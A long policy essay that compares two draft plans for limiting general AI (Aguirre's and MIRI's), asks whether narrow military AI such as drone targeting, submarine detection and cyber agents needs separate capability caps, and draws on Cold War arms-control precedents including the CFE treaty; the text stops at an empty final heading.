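# Capping narrow military AI alongside limits on general AI

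## What a limit on general AI leaves uncapped

Armed forces have uses for many kinds of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military systems, covers autonomous systems and tools that support commanders' decisions. It urges policymakers to debate particular types of system instead of "AI" in general.

Several proposals for international control target general AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task at a high level, usually with little human supervision. A rule that bans or restricts such systems is a *generality limit*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, have each drafted a plan for one. A generality limit leaves *narrow systems* legal, meaning AI for one task or domain, however well it performs there. A state could therefore obey the limit and still build superhuman programs for breaking into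 computer networks, choosing targets or tracking people. A treaty might address this with *capability caps*, which are binding upper limits on what a state's AI may do in one military domain, or on how much of that AI the state may hold.

### Generality, capability and autonomy

Developers train narrow AI for a particular task or a small set of tasks, and must retrain it for new ones. A top chess program may find moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that this predictable scope separates narrow AI from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which perform many tasks that nobody trained them for. Narrow AI can still be powerful. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers could probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to beat people at it.

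The boundary between narrow and general AI is blurred. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme that sorted systems as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced those two categories with a graded scale of breadth, which gives treaty drafters no obvious place to draw the line. A state could also combine several narrow programs into one system that does much of what a general one would.

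Capability, which is how well a system performs, is separate from breadth, and autonomy is separate from both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An excellent ship-recognition program, for example, may do nothing until an officer opens a photograph. A weak agent can run unattended on simple work, much as an old contact mine acts with no human involvement and almost no capability.

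Crossing breadth with autonomy gives four kinds of military system. The examples are hypothetical.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A program that marks ships in satellite photographs for an analyst | A drone that finds and attacks a warship with no further orders |
| **General** | A language model that drafts plans and answers questions for a staff officer | An agent that runs intelligence, supply and cyberattacks for a whole campaign |

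A limit aimed at systems that are both general and autonomous reaches only the campaign agent.

### The argument for a second set of limits

A limit on general AI closes one route to military dominance, but narrow systems may open another. A state that fears a rival will take that other route may refuse the limit, or sign it and later withdraw. This is the case for pairing the limit with one on narrow military AI. The argument is an inference from separate claims by writers who mostly had other purposes.

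Much of the literature calls the feared outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on the rest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts "complete dominance" for whoever first has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts in every field. According to the same paper, superintelligence would give a state such an advantage only if it produced a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, rather than a gradual improvement. Aguirre doubts that any state could control such a system. If so, a limit on generality would prevent an advantage that no state could have gained anyway. That hardly weakens the case for the limit, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

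The claim about narrow systems has less support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects proposed routes to dominance, including superhuman hacking, massive coordinated drone swarms and defences that would undo nuclear deterrence. Although each sounds like a narrow capability, most of the writers proposing them expect a general AI to come first and then invent the weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as the default course, in which a project automates AI development and then the development of other technologies. It also raises the possibility that a project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability and never built superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that several superhuman narrow systems might together match the economic benefits of a general one. Nobody has shown that they could match its military effects.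 Commanding a war has no clear score, unlike recognising ships or some kinds of hacking.

States have reason to invest in narrow military AI whether or not it brings dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats deterrence and nonproliferation as means of survival, but argues that states must also stay competitive. Its military priorities are a secure supply of drones, AI in command and control, and AI for cyber-offence.

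An opposing view is that narrow advantages are too small or too brief to need a treaty. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, partly because a laggard can use its competitors' models. It also reports the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that view is right, it is also a reason to limit the number of drones by treaty.

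The best historical evidence for the sceptical case comes from *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), which studies how electricity changed warfare between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War. Its effects were spread across many uses and took decades to arrive. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it could not electrify its forces as Britain did because its civilian electrical industry was weak. Russia came closer to parity in submarines, a much narrower technology, and had 18 diesel-electric boats before the First World War. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. This is one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and AI need not follow the same timetable.

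Ding and Dafoe's findings support the claim that the advantage would be too small better than the claim that it would be too brief. An isolated success did not make Russia a leading electrical power, but the countries with strong industries kept their lead. A state that expects to fall behind slowly and permanently has as much reason to want caps as one that fears a sudden blow. But it would struggle to write them. Ding and Dafoe expect the largest gains in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics, where there is often no separate weapon to limit. The argument for pairing caps on narrow military AI with limits on general AI is more plausible for a capability that could shift the balance quickly by itself, as some writers claim cyber-offence could.

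The remaining prediction is that states would refuse or leave a limit on general AI if narrow military systems stayed uncapped. Aguirre writes that no participant in the race to general AI stops alone, because whenever someone proposes stopping, others reply that the rival will rush ahead. Extending this to narrow systems is reasonable, but at least one historical case fits it poorly. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) records that the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces, in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. The lack of a cap on those weapons did not prevent the signing, though the US Senate never ratified the treaty, for other reasons. Capping narrow and general AI together could also make agreement harder, because a state that leads in drones or hacking tools would give up more under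 the combined deal and might reject a limit on general AI that it would have accepted on its own.

The case for capping narrow military AI alongside general AI depends on uncertain judgments about particular states and domains. It can also rest on more modest grounds than preventing one state's dominance. Vaynman and Volpe list the ordinary benefits of arms control as less spending on arms races, weaker incentives for conflict and a lower risk of war. A narrow system can threaten all of these without making any state dominant.

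### Four forms of cap

Suppose two states want to limit anti-ship drones, uncrewed aircraft that find a warship and strike it. They could write the cap in four forms. The figures below are invented.

A *quantitative cap* limits how many items of a given type each side may hold, such as 300 armed anti-ship drones. Inspectors can count airframes, given a rule on what counts as one. But the cap doesn't limit quality, so a software update could double the hit rate of all 300 drones in an afternoon without changing the count.

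A *functional cap* prohibits a system from doing a particular thing. Here, no drone may attack a ship until a person has approved that ship as a target, which keeps the user in the role that Feng and colleagues call approver. The rule doesn't limit how many drones there are, their range or their accuracy. Compliance depends on code, and an operator might remove the approval step minutes before an attack.

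A *performance cap* is a maximum score or effect that the states set on an agreed test. For instance, the drone may hit no more than 40 per cent of its targets in trials against decoy ships under radio jamming. This kind of cap most directly limits what the other side fears. But the owner has a strong incentive to make its drones underperform in the trial, and the opponent would learn from an honest trial how to defeat them.

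An *input threshold* limits the computation or data used to make a system, as a proxy for its capability. The two states might forbid using more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train the drone's guidance software. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, a general model from 2023, which is two thousand times as much. A threshold low enough to constrain a narrow system would therefore be far below one designed for general models. Aguirre also notes that better data and algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. A fixed threshold would therefore permit better drones every year.

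### What inspectors can see, and what else they learn

A cap is worth little if the other side cannot verify compliance. Vaynman and Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, in 29 episodes, and graded each on two scales.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outside observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on their physical features, how far their development diverges, how they are deployed, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intelligence gathering or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

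*Integration* is how deeply a technology is built into a state's armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and how much each additional unit costs. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the state being inspected. For example, they write that inspectors who visit a civilian factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones would also learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work.

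| Technology | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles from 1970; early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles to monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Production of nuclear material | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
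| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; satellites from 1970 | Almost no agreements: the "dead zone" |

Ballistic missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries then agreed to limits.

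Arms control for satellites was easier at first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit without providing for verification, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a violation. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to meet and dock, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many other purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the disclosures from inspection could pose "an unacceptable risk".

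Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone. They expect it to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in source code. They also expect AI to spread through so many systems that opening the code to inspectors would expose far more than the treaty covers. They advise regulating behaviour, whose effects other states can observe, rather than possession. The drawback is that states can respond only after the damage is done.

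Their data don't fully support this verdict. They left out technologies that merely enable or enhance weapons, such as electricity, and much of AI is of that kind. Their placement of AI is a forecast, and it treats AI as one technology, whereas a cap would apply to one narrow system. Narrow systems would probably get different grades if each were assessed separately. Cyber-offence tools are already among the dead-zone cases, and surveillance software that both the police and the army use belongs with them. An anti-ship drone looks easier to cap, at least as an airframe, because a machine that carries a warhead big enough to cripple a warship differs visibly from a delivery drone and has few other uses. However, its guidance software may share code with much of the fleet.

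With AI caps, distinguishability has to cover the boundary between military systems that the cap limits and those it permits, as well as the one between military and civilian uses. An inspector may have to tell apart two drones on the same deck that are identical except that one waits for approval before it strikes.

Five questions follow for any precedent, whether a weapons treaty or a current AI rule:

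- What does the rule cap: a weapon, a function, a test result or an input?
- In what unit does it state the limit, and how well does that unit track the danger?
- Who can see whether a state complies, and by what means?
- How fast could a state reverse its compliance? Arms controllers call this *breakout time*, the time a state would need to go from its permitted position to a prohibited capability.
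- What does an inspection give away about forces, software or industries that the rule does not cover?

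## Two draft plans to limit general AI, and where military systems fall

There is no agreed way to measure how general an AI system is, so anyone drafting a limit on generality has to measure something else. Aguirre and MIRI both chose computation, but MIRI's ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Both plans leave most narrow military systems legal, but the MIRI draft would restrict some that its drafters probably did not have in mind.

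### Aguirre's caps, liability rules and risk tiers

Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence by capping computation, and manage AGI (artificial general intelligence) through liability law and licensing. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the most acute risks come from that combination.

He proposes two caps. No AI output may depend on more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total, which was more than anyone had used to train a system when he published the plan in March 2025. And no system may run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, the speed of roughly 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The total counts all the computation that went into a model, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, the larger model's training counts too, so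 a state couldn't get under the cap by copying a large model's skills into a small one.

Computation is only an indirect measure of risk, and Aguirre admits that the cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems". He adds that the cap probably won't prevent an AGI that could cause acute harm unless it is set quite low, so he wants further rules for systems below it.

One set of rules concerns liability. In the United States, people harmed by a product of this kind would normally have to show that someone was at fault. For systems that combine all three properties, Aguirre would remove that requirement by imposing strict liability on every party responsible for the system. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to the ordinary rules through a safe harbour if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable,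 or if it stayed below a computation threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.

The other set is a licensing scheme. It relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
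| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with a killswitch and other controls |
| 4 | Any system above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These rules suit companies better than armed forces. An air force that writes its own targeting software has little reason to fear a lawsuit from the people it attacks, and its own government would license it. Only the computation caps, which Aguirre wants in an international agreement, would restrain one state to protect others.

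In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, Aguirre briefly discusses military use. He writes that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. He recommends large government programmes to develop controllable AI and verifiably secure software. That would make military AI more reliable without limiting what it can do, and a rival might well prefer that its opponent's targeting software stayed unreliable.

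Aguirre's closest approach to a cap on narrow systems is a footnote suggesting that an expert virology system should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The same reasoning could apply to a program that finds submarines or breaks into networks, but Aguirre does not extend it to military systems.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead it through a two-member Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Its main limits on training are:

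- Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is illegal.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must first report all its code and give the technical body supervised access to its data.
- Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs no approval.
- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is illegal above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

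Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as the main limit would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what systems can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and many were freely available to download. A treaty could not recall those models, but it might stop people from substantially improving them, which is why existing models have a separate limit.

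The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose training more effective or let developers train outside monitored sites. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, with examples such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. It doesn't mention weapons. Research on better torpedo guidance would therefore stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. But the article also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, with no exception for chips that go into drones or missiles. This restriction could slow narrow military AI more than any of the training thresholds.

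The technical body may grant carve-outs from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives narrow safety and medical purposes as examples. A navy could apply under the "other activities" wording, but the United States and China could each veto the carve-out. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a version of the same article on the website of a book about superintelligence, instead requires a two-thirds vote of the council. If the council had only two members, both would still have to agree, but on a larger council a state might win a military carve-out over its rival's objection.

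### Military provisions in the MIRI draft

None of the fifteen articles caps a military capability directly. The only rule on military use is in an appendix, where Scher and colleagues sketch what they call a hypothetical path to the treaty. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. The promise would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

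This functional cap is weak because it covers first use but not possession, doesn't protect military networks, and comes with no inspections. At the second stage, the two countries would confidentially tell each other every year about the purpose and capabilities of their "high-consequence" AI systems, which might include military ones. At the third stage, they would negotiate limits on training. The appendix combines a rule on military use with a limit on generality, but it treats the rule mainly as a way to build confidence before the limit.

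Two of the articles could support stronger caps. Article IV lets the technical body halt an approved training run if the model shows "worrisome" capabilities. Article XIII lets the body test models that developers have trained legally. According to the commentary, this could include testing for dangerous abilities in specific domains. The drafters want these tests mainly so that the body can adjust its computation thresholds. With an agreed maximum score for, say, hacking, the body could also use the tests to enforce a performance cap, though the drafters don't propose this.

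Other provisions depend on military capability. Article XII allows a state, as a last resort, to sabotage another's superintelligence project through cyber operations or to destroy its hardware by force. Article X relies on national intelligence agencies to detect cheating, using methods that the draft defines to include cyber and signals intelligence. A separate cap on cyber-offence or surveillance would therefore weaken enforcement of the limit on general AI. Negotiators would have to either exempt enforcement from the cap, which would give every state a reason to keep the tools, or rely on other means such as sanctions and inspections.

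The rule on chips could also restrict some weapons by accident. It covers chips in the same place, even if they aren't connected, and sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on their combined memory. Suppose each drone in a hangar carries an AI chip with 8 gigabytes of memory. A hangar with 161 drones would exceed the limit, and the state would have to declare it and open it to monitoring. Read literally, the rule caps the number of such drones that a state may store together in secret. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt chips inside vehicles.

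The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at military data centres than at civilian ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might consider this unfair.

### Three military systems under both plans

The following three systems are hypothetical, and their training figures are invented. The first is a small vision model that recognises targets for a drone. The second is a network of underwater sensors with a model that picks out submarines from ocean noise. The third is an agent that breaks into computer networks. A state builds it by further training an existing general model.

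| System | Training computation | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone vision model | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | Free to train; needs a safety case and audits if the drone attacks by itself | Free |
| Submarine-detection network | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free to train; may need a safety case | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Cyber agent | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the existing model, plus 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Below the cap; needs an approved safety and security plan | Needs American and Chinese approval for the further training |

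The drone vision model's computation figure is realistic for a capable narrow system. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The MIRI limits would not apply to training at that scale.

Under Aguirre's plan, the drone model's tier depends on its use. He doesn't count image classifiers as strongly autonomous, so a model that only marks ships for an officer is strong in intelligence at most. If the same model guides a drone that chooses and attacks ships unaided, the whole system is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, so it moves up to tier 2. Its developer must then show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. This test suits weapons poorly because they are meant to do major harm. Regulators would have to decide which people to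 count when assessing harm, and Aguirre's tiers don't settle that.

**The submarine-detection network** matters because a submarine carrying nuclear missiles protects its owner from a disarming first strike only while it stays hidden. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would make such a strike reliable, because the defender could use decoys or vary its routines and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. A detection network could therefore provoke a crisis even if it worked poorly.

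The MIRI draft would subject this network to much stronger checks than Aguirre's plan would, only because of how much computation the network uses. The US Navy would have to give the technical body access to its sonar recordings and get a Chinese inspector's approval. The recordings might reveal where the navy's sensors are and which Chinese submarines they can already detect. Scher and colleagues expect some training data to be classified and forbid inspectors to remove any of it, but an inspector could still remember what the recordings showed. China could also block the network by refusing approval.

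The book website's draft is easier for a navy to accept. Its inspection agency keeps the details of an approved run confidential unless it finds a violation, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body pass information about every declared run to both governments.

A navy would probably avoid the problem by training a smaller model. It could stay below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and still use about fifty times AlphaFold's computation. The limit would also become less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for sonar, a network that needed 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could be trained within the limit about a year later. The estimate comes from general-purpose AI, and the treaty would try to slow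 such progress, but research on specific applications such as sonar would continue.

**The cyber agent.** Of the three systems, the cyber agent faces the strictest rules under Aguirre's plan, since it is autonomous, general and highly capable. Its total computation, just over 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is well under the cap, so he would license it instead of banning it. Despite having all three dangerous properties, it might also escape strict liability. It would qualify for the safe harbour if regulators set the computation threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the highest level he allows.

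Under the MIRI draft, the state could keep using the existing model however much computation went into it, and only further training would count toward the limits. The state could train the agent with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling anyone. Training at 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval, and training above 10<sup>23</sup> would be illegal. The state might not need further training at all. The draft defines training as changing a model's internal parameters, so giving the model hacking tools, instructions and a way to store notes would not count. Scher and colleagues recognise that new prompting methods might make an old model much more capable, and they would let the technical body track such advances.

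This leaves a large gap for cyber-offence. The draft permits running old models because its drafters judged in 2025 that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. A model can be far too weak to do that and still be dangerous when used for hacking. The gap also widens the longer the treaty is delayed, since developers could legally build later agents on any model finished before it takes effect. The no-first-use promise would restrict some attacks by these agents, but it would not stop a state from building them.

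### Other plans, and the doubts about arms control

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a more sweeping treaty in *A Narrow Path*. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique, describes the proposal's first phase as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Aguirre describes a plan to run all frontier AI development through a single international body, with outright prohibitions instead of his graduated tiers. He supports it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. A moratorium on the most powerful models would not by itself cover the drone vision model or a small sonar model.

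Work on military AI tends to start from the weapon instead of the model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for distinct rules on weapons that run on modern AI, which existing treaties don't distinguish from older autonomous weapons. It warns that such weapons may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and that they often use models from civilian research. Such rules could cover a targeting drone however little computation went into it. But they would not limit civilian models, so a state could still build its next weapon from one, which a limit on generality is meant to prevent.

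Contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe again place AI in the dead zone.

Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. Their inspectors would count chips and check how developers use them, without first deciding whether a model is military. This works for general AI as long as building it takes thousands of specialised chips. It works much less well for a drone vision model, which a state could train on a handful of chips that no inspector would see. The dead-zone objection is therefore stronger against caps on narrow military AI than against a limit on general AI.

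Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. These differences could help with capability caps. Distinct hardware would probably help more than watermarks, since a state could copy a model's software onto ordinary chips without the watermark. But labelling a submarine-detection network as military would not limit how many submarines it finds. The members would still have to agree on a cap, and each would have to accept that its rivals could see which of its systems were military.

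## Counting and inspecting weapons under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

Tanks and combat aircraft are among the weapons that Vaynman and Volpe consider easy to distinguish but widely used. States have nevertheless capped their numbers and let foreign officers count them under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

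According to its text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's main aim is to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. It covers five kinds of weapon in the land area from the Atlantic to the Urals. Its drafters were not thinking of AI, so the AI rules discussed below are hypothetical applications of their method.

### Ceilings, zones and storage

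Each alliance had the same ceilings, and no single state could hold more than about a third of all the weapons in the area.

| Weapon | Each alliance | In active units | Any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit | 5,150 |
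| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit | 1,500 |

The negotiators drew four zones, each inside the next, because a single limit for all of Europe would have let an alliance mass its tanks on one border. In the smallest zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, each alliance could keep 7,500 tanks in active units. The next zone added several western Soviet military districts and countries such as France, and its limit of 10,300 included the tanks in the smallest zone. The limit was 11,800 for the third zone and 16,500 for the whole area. The difference, 4,700, was the limit for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the area, which included Norway, Turkey and the Soviet Caucasus.

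The treaty set no regional limits on aircraft and helicopters. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, explains that they move too easily for anyone to enforce or verify such limits. Software moves even more easily, so a regional limit on hacking tools would have little effect.

Tanks above the limit on active units had to stay in storage behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, a state had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out, and each alliance could have at most 550 stored tanks out at once. These rules lengthened breakout time, because an alliance preparing to attack with its stored tanks would have had to announce their removal six weeks ahead or commit a violation that satellites could detect.

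### Deciding what counted

The treaty defines weapons mostly by measurable features. A battle tank is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. Newer wheeled vehicles also count if they meet the other criteria. The weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so a state couldn't change a vehicle's category by unloading it. Artillery starts at a calibre of 100 millimetres.

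To prevent arguments over individual vehicles, states agreed on a list of existing types in the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (Federation of American Scientists). Every version of a listed tank counts as that tank. The list includes both the T-34, a Soviet tank from the Second World War, and the American M-1. Each counts as one tank toward the ceiling, since the negotiators did not try to weigh quality.

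For each type of weapon, states exchanged black-and-white photographs from the side, the front and above, with a measuring gauge in view. They also exchanged a few technical facts, which for a tank were its type, national name, gun calibre and weight, and for a combat aircraft only its type and national name. A state had to notify the others when it brought a new version into service, but it didn't have to supply new photographs if the version looked much the same from outside. A state could therefore bring a better fire-control computer into service without giving other states any evidence of it that they could check.

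**Look-alikes.** Armies build many vehicles on the chassis of a troop carrier, including command posts and repair vehicles. These were exempt from the limits if they had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. The test was a physical one. To take a Soviet MT-LB off the count, for example, its owner had to remove the left-hand seats and weld an ammunition rack to the side and floor at six points or more. Inspectors could have the hatches opened and look inside.

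Aircraft built for basic flying training don't count toward the treaty's limits, even if they have limited armament for practice. The Alpha Jet E is listed as a trainer and the Alpha Jet A as a combat aircraft. A state could also take certain combat-capable trainers off the count by removing their weapon components and wiring, and inspectors could have the access panels removed to check. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with bombers in SALT II and later in START.

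The treaty counted every weapon that fit a definition and was in the area, unless it met one of seven exceptions, such as being in manufacture, in a museum or in use only for research. The exception also had to match the state's normal practice. The US commentary gives the example of a state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research and suddenly declared 500. Other states could challenge that figure, and the state claiming the exemption had to prove that it applied.

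### Declarations, inspections and destruction

States told one another every year what weapons they held and where. The UK government (2014), for instance, published figures for each member's holdings as of 1 January. The treaty's inspections existed to test these declarations, which states did not accept simply by receiving them.

Inspectors visited a sample of declared units, each typically a regiment or brigade. The quotas in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* varied by treaty phase. The last column applies them to a state with 200 declared units.

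| Phase | Share of units open to inspection | Inspections of a state with 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 per cent | 40 |
| Next three years, while states destroyed weapons | 10 per cent a year | 20 a year |
| Following 120 days | 20 per cent | 40 |
| From then on | 15 per cent a year | 30 a year |

Inspecting a sample of sites can be enough to catch cheating that involves many of them. Suppose the state hid extra tanks at ten of its 200 units. Thirty random inspections in the first year would have about an 81 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten, compared with 15 per cent if the state hid the tanks at a single unit. A dangerous number of hidden tanks would probably fill many sites, so the inspections were most likely to catch the most serious cheating.

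Inspectors also relied on surprise. According to the official US history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods*, inspectors gave 36 hours' notice of their arrival in the country and named the site between one and 16 hours after landing. The host could not refuse and normally had to get them there within nine hours, which is less time than it takes to move a tank battalion out of sight.

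The treaty allowed challenge inspections of areas that a state had not declared, each up to 65 square kilometres. The limit on these inspections was at first 15 per cent of the number of inspections of declared units, and later 23 per cent. The host could refuse within two hours, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. According to the history, giving that assurance would be difficult if another state had photographs of tanks at the site.

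The inspections revealed little beyond the number and type of weapons. Inspectors could go only as close as they needed to confirm these by eye. Hosts could shroud sensitive equipment and close off any room whose doors were two metres wide or less, because no tank would fit through. These limits made inspection tolerable to armed forces whose plans depended on their tanks and aircraft.

States had 40 months to destroy their surplus weapons, and had to destroy a quarter within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28. They could also turn some weapons into targets, museum pieces or civilian vehicles. Inspectors could watch the destruction without using up their quotas, and host states could not refuse them. A tank had to arrive with its hull, turret and main gun, so that a state could not destroy an empty shell and keep the gun. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official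 history, teams typically recorded serial numbers at the start, checked them against the site's logbook, and perhaps watched one or two items being destroyed.

The treaty allowed former Warsaw Pact members to inspect one another's destruction sites, which could leave NATO teams unable to confirm the destruction themselves. In the autumn of 1993 a NATO team went to Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 troop carriers. A Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, and the Slovaks had scrapped the remains. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the inspections, the NATO team had no definite proof that those 44 had been destroyed. The same thing had happened to NATO teams several times before.

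### What the treaty achieved

States had destroyed about 70,000 weapons by May 2003, according to an American treaty compliance officer quoted in *Russian military experts conduct CFE inspection at Incirlik* (Tredway, 2003). According to the official history, there were "hundreds, indeed thousands" of inspections over the treaty's life.

It is harder to say how much of the disarmament the treaty caused. The Soviet Union and then Russia withdrew more than 700,000 military personnel from Germany and eastern Europe between 1989 and 1994, and the official history credits wider political change as well as the treaty. Some tanks would have rusted or been scrapped without the treaty. The treaty more clearly helped by making the decline visible to every member and limiting a later build-up.

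The ceilings limited the number of weapons but not their quality. The United States reached its ceilings partly by passing equipment on to allies and partly by scrapping M-47 tanks, a design from the early 1950s. Contractors cut up 632 of them at Buccino in Italy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. When every tank counts equally toward a ceiling, a state will scrap its oldest first, which raises the average quality of those that remain. A cap on AI-guided weapons would create the same incentive, and states can replace software much faster than tanks.

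### Evasion and collapse

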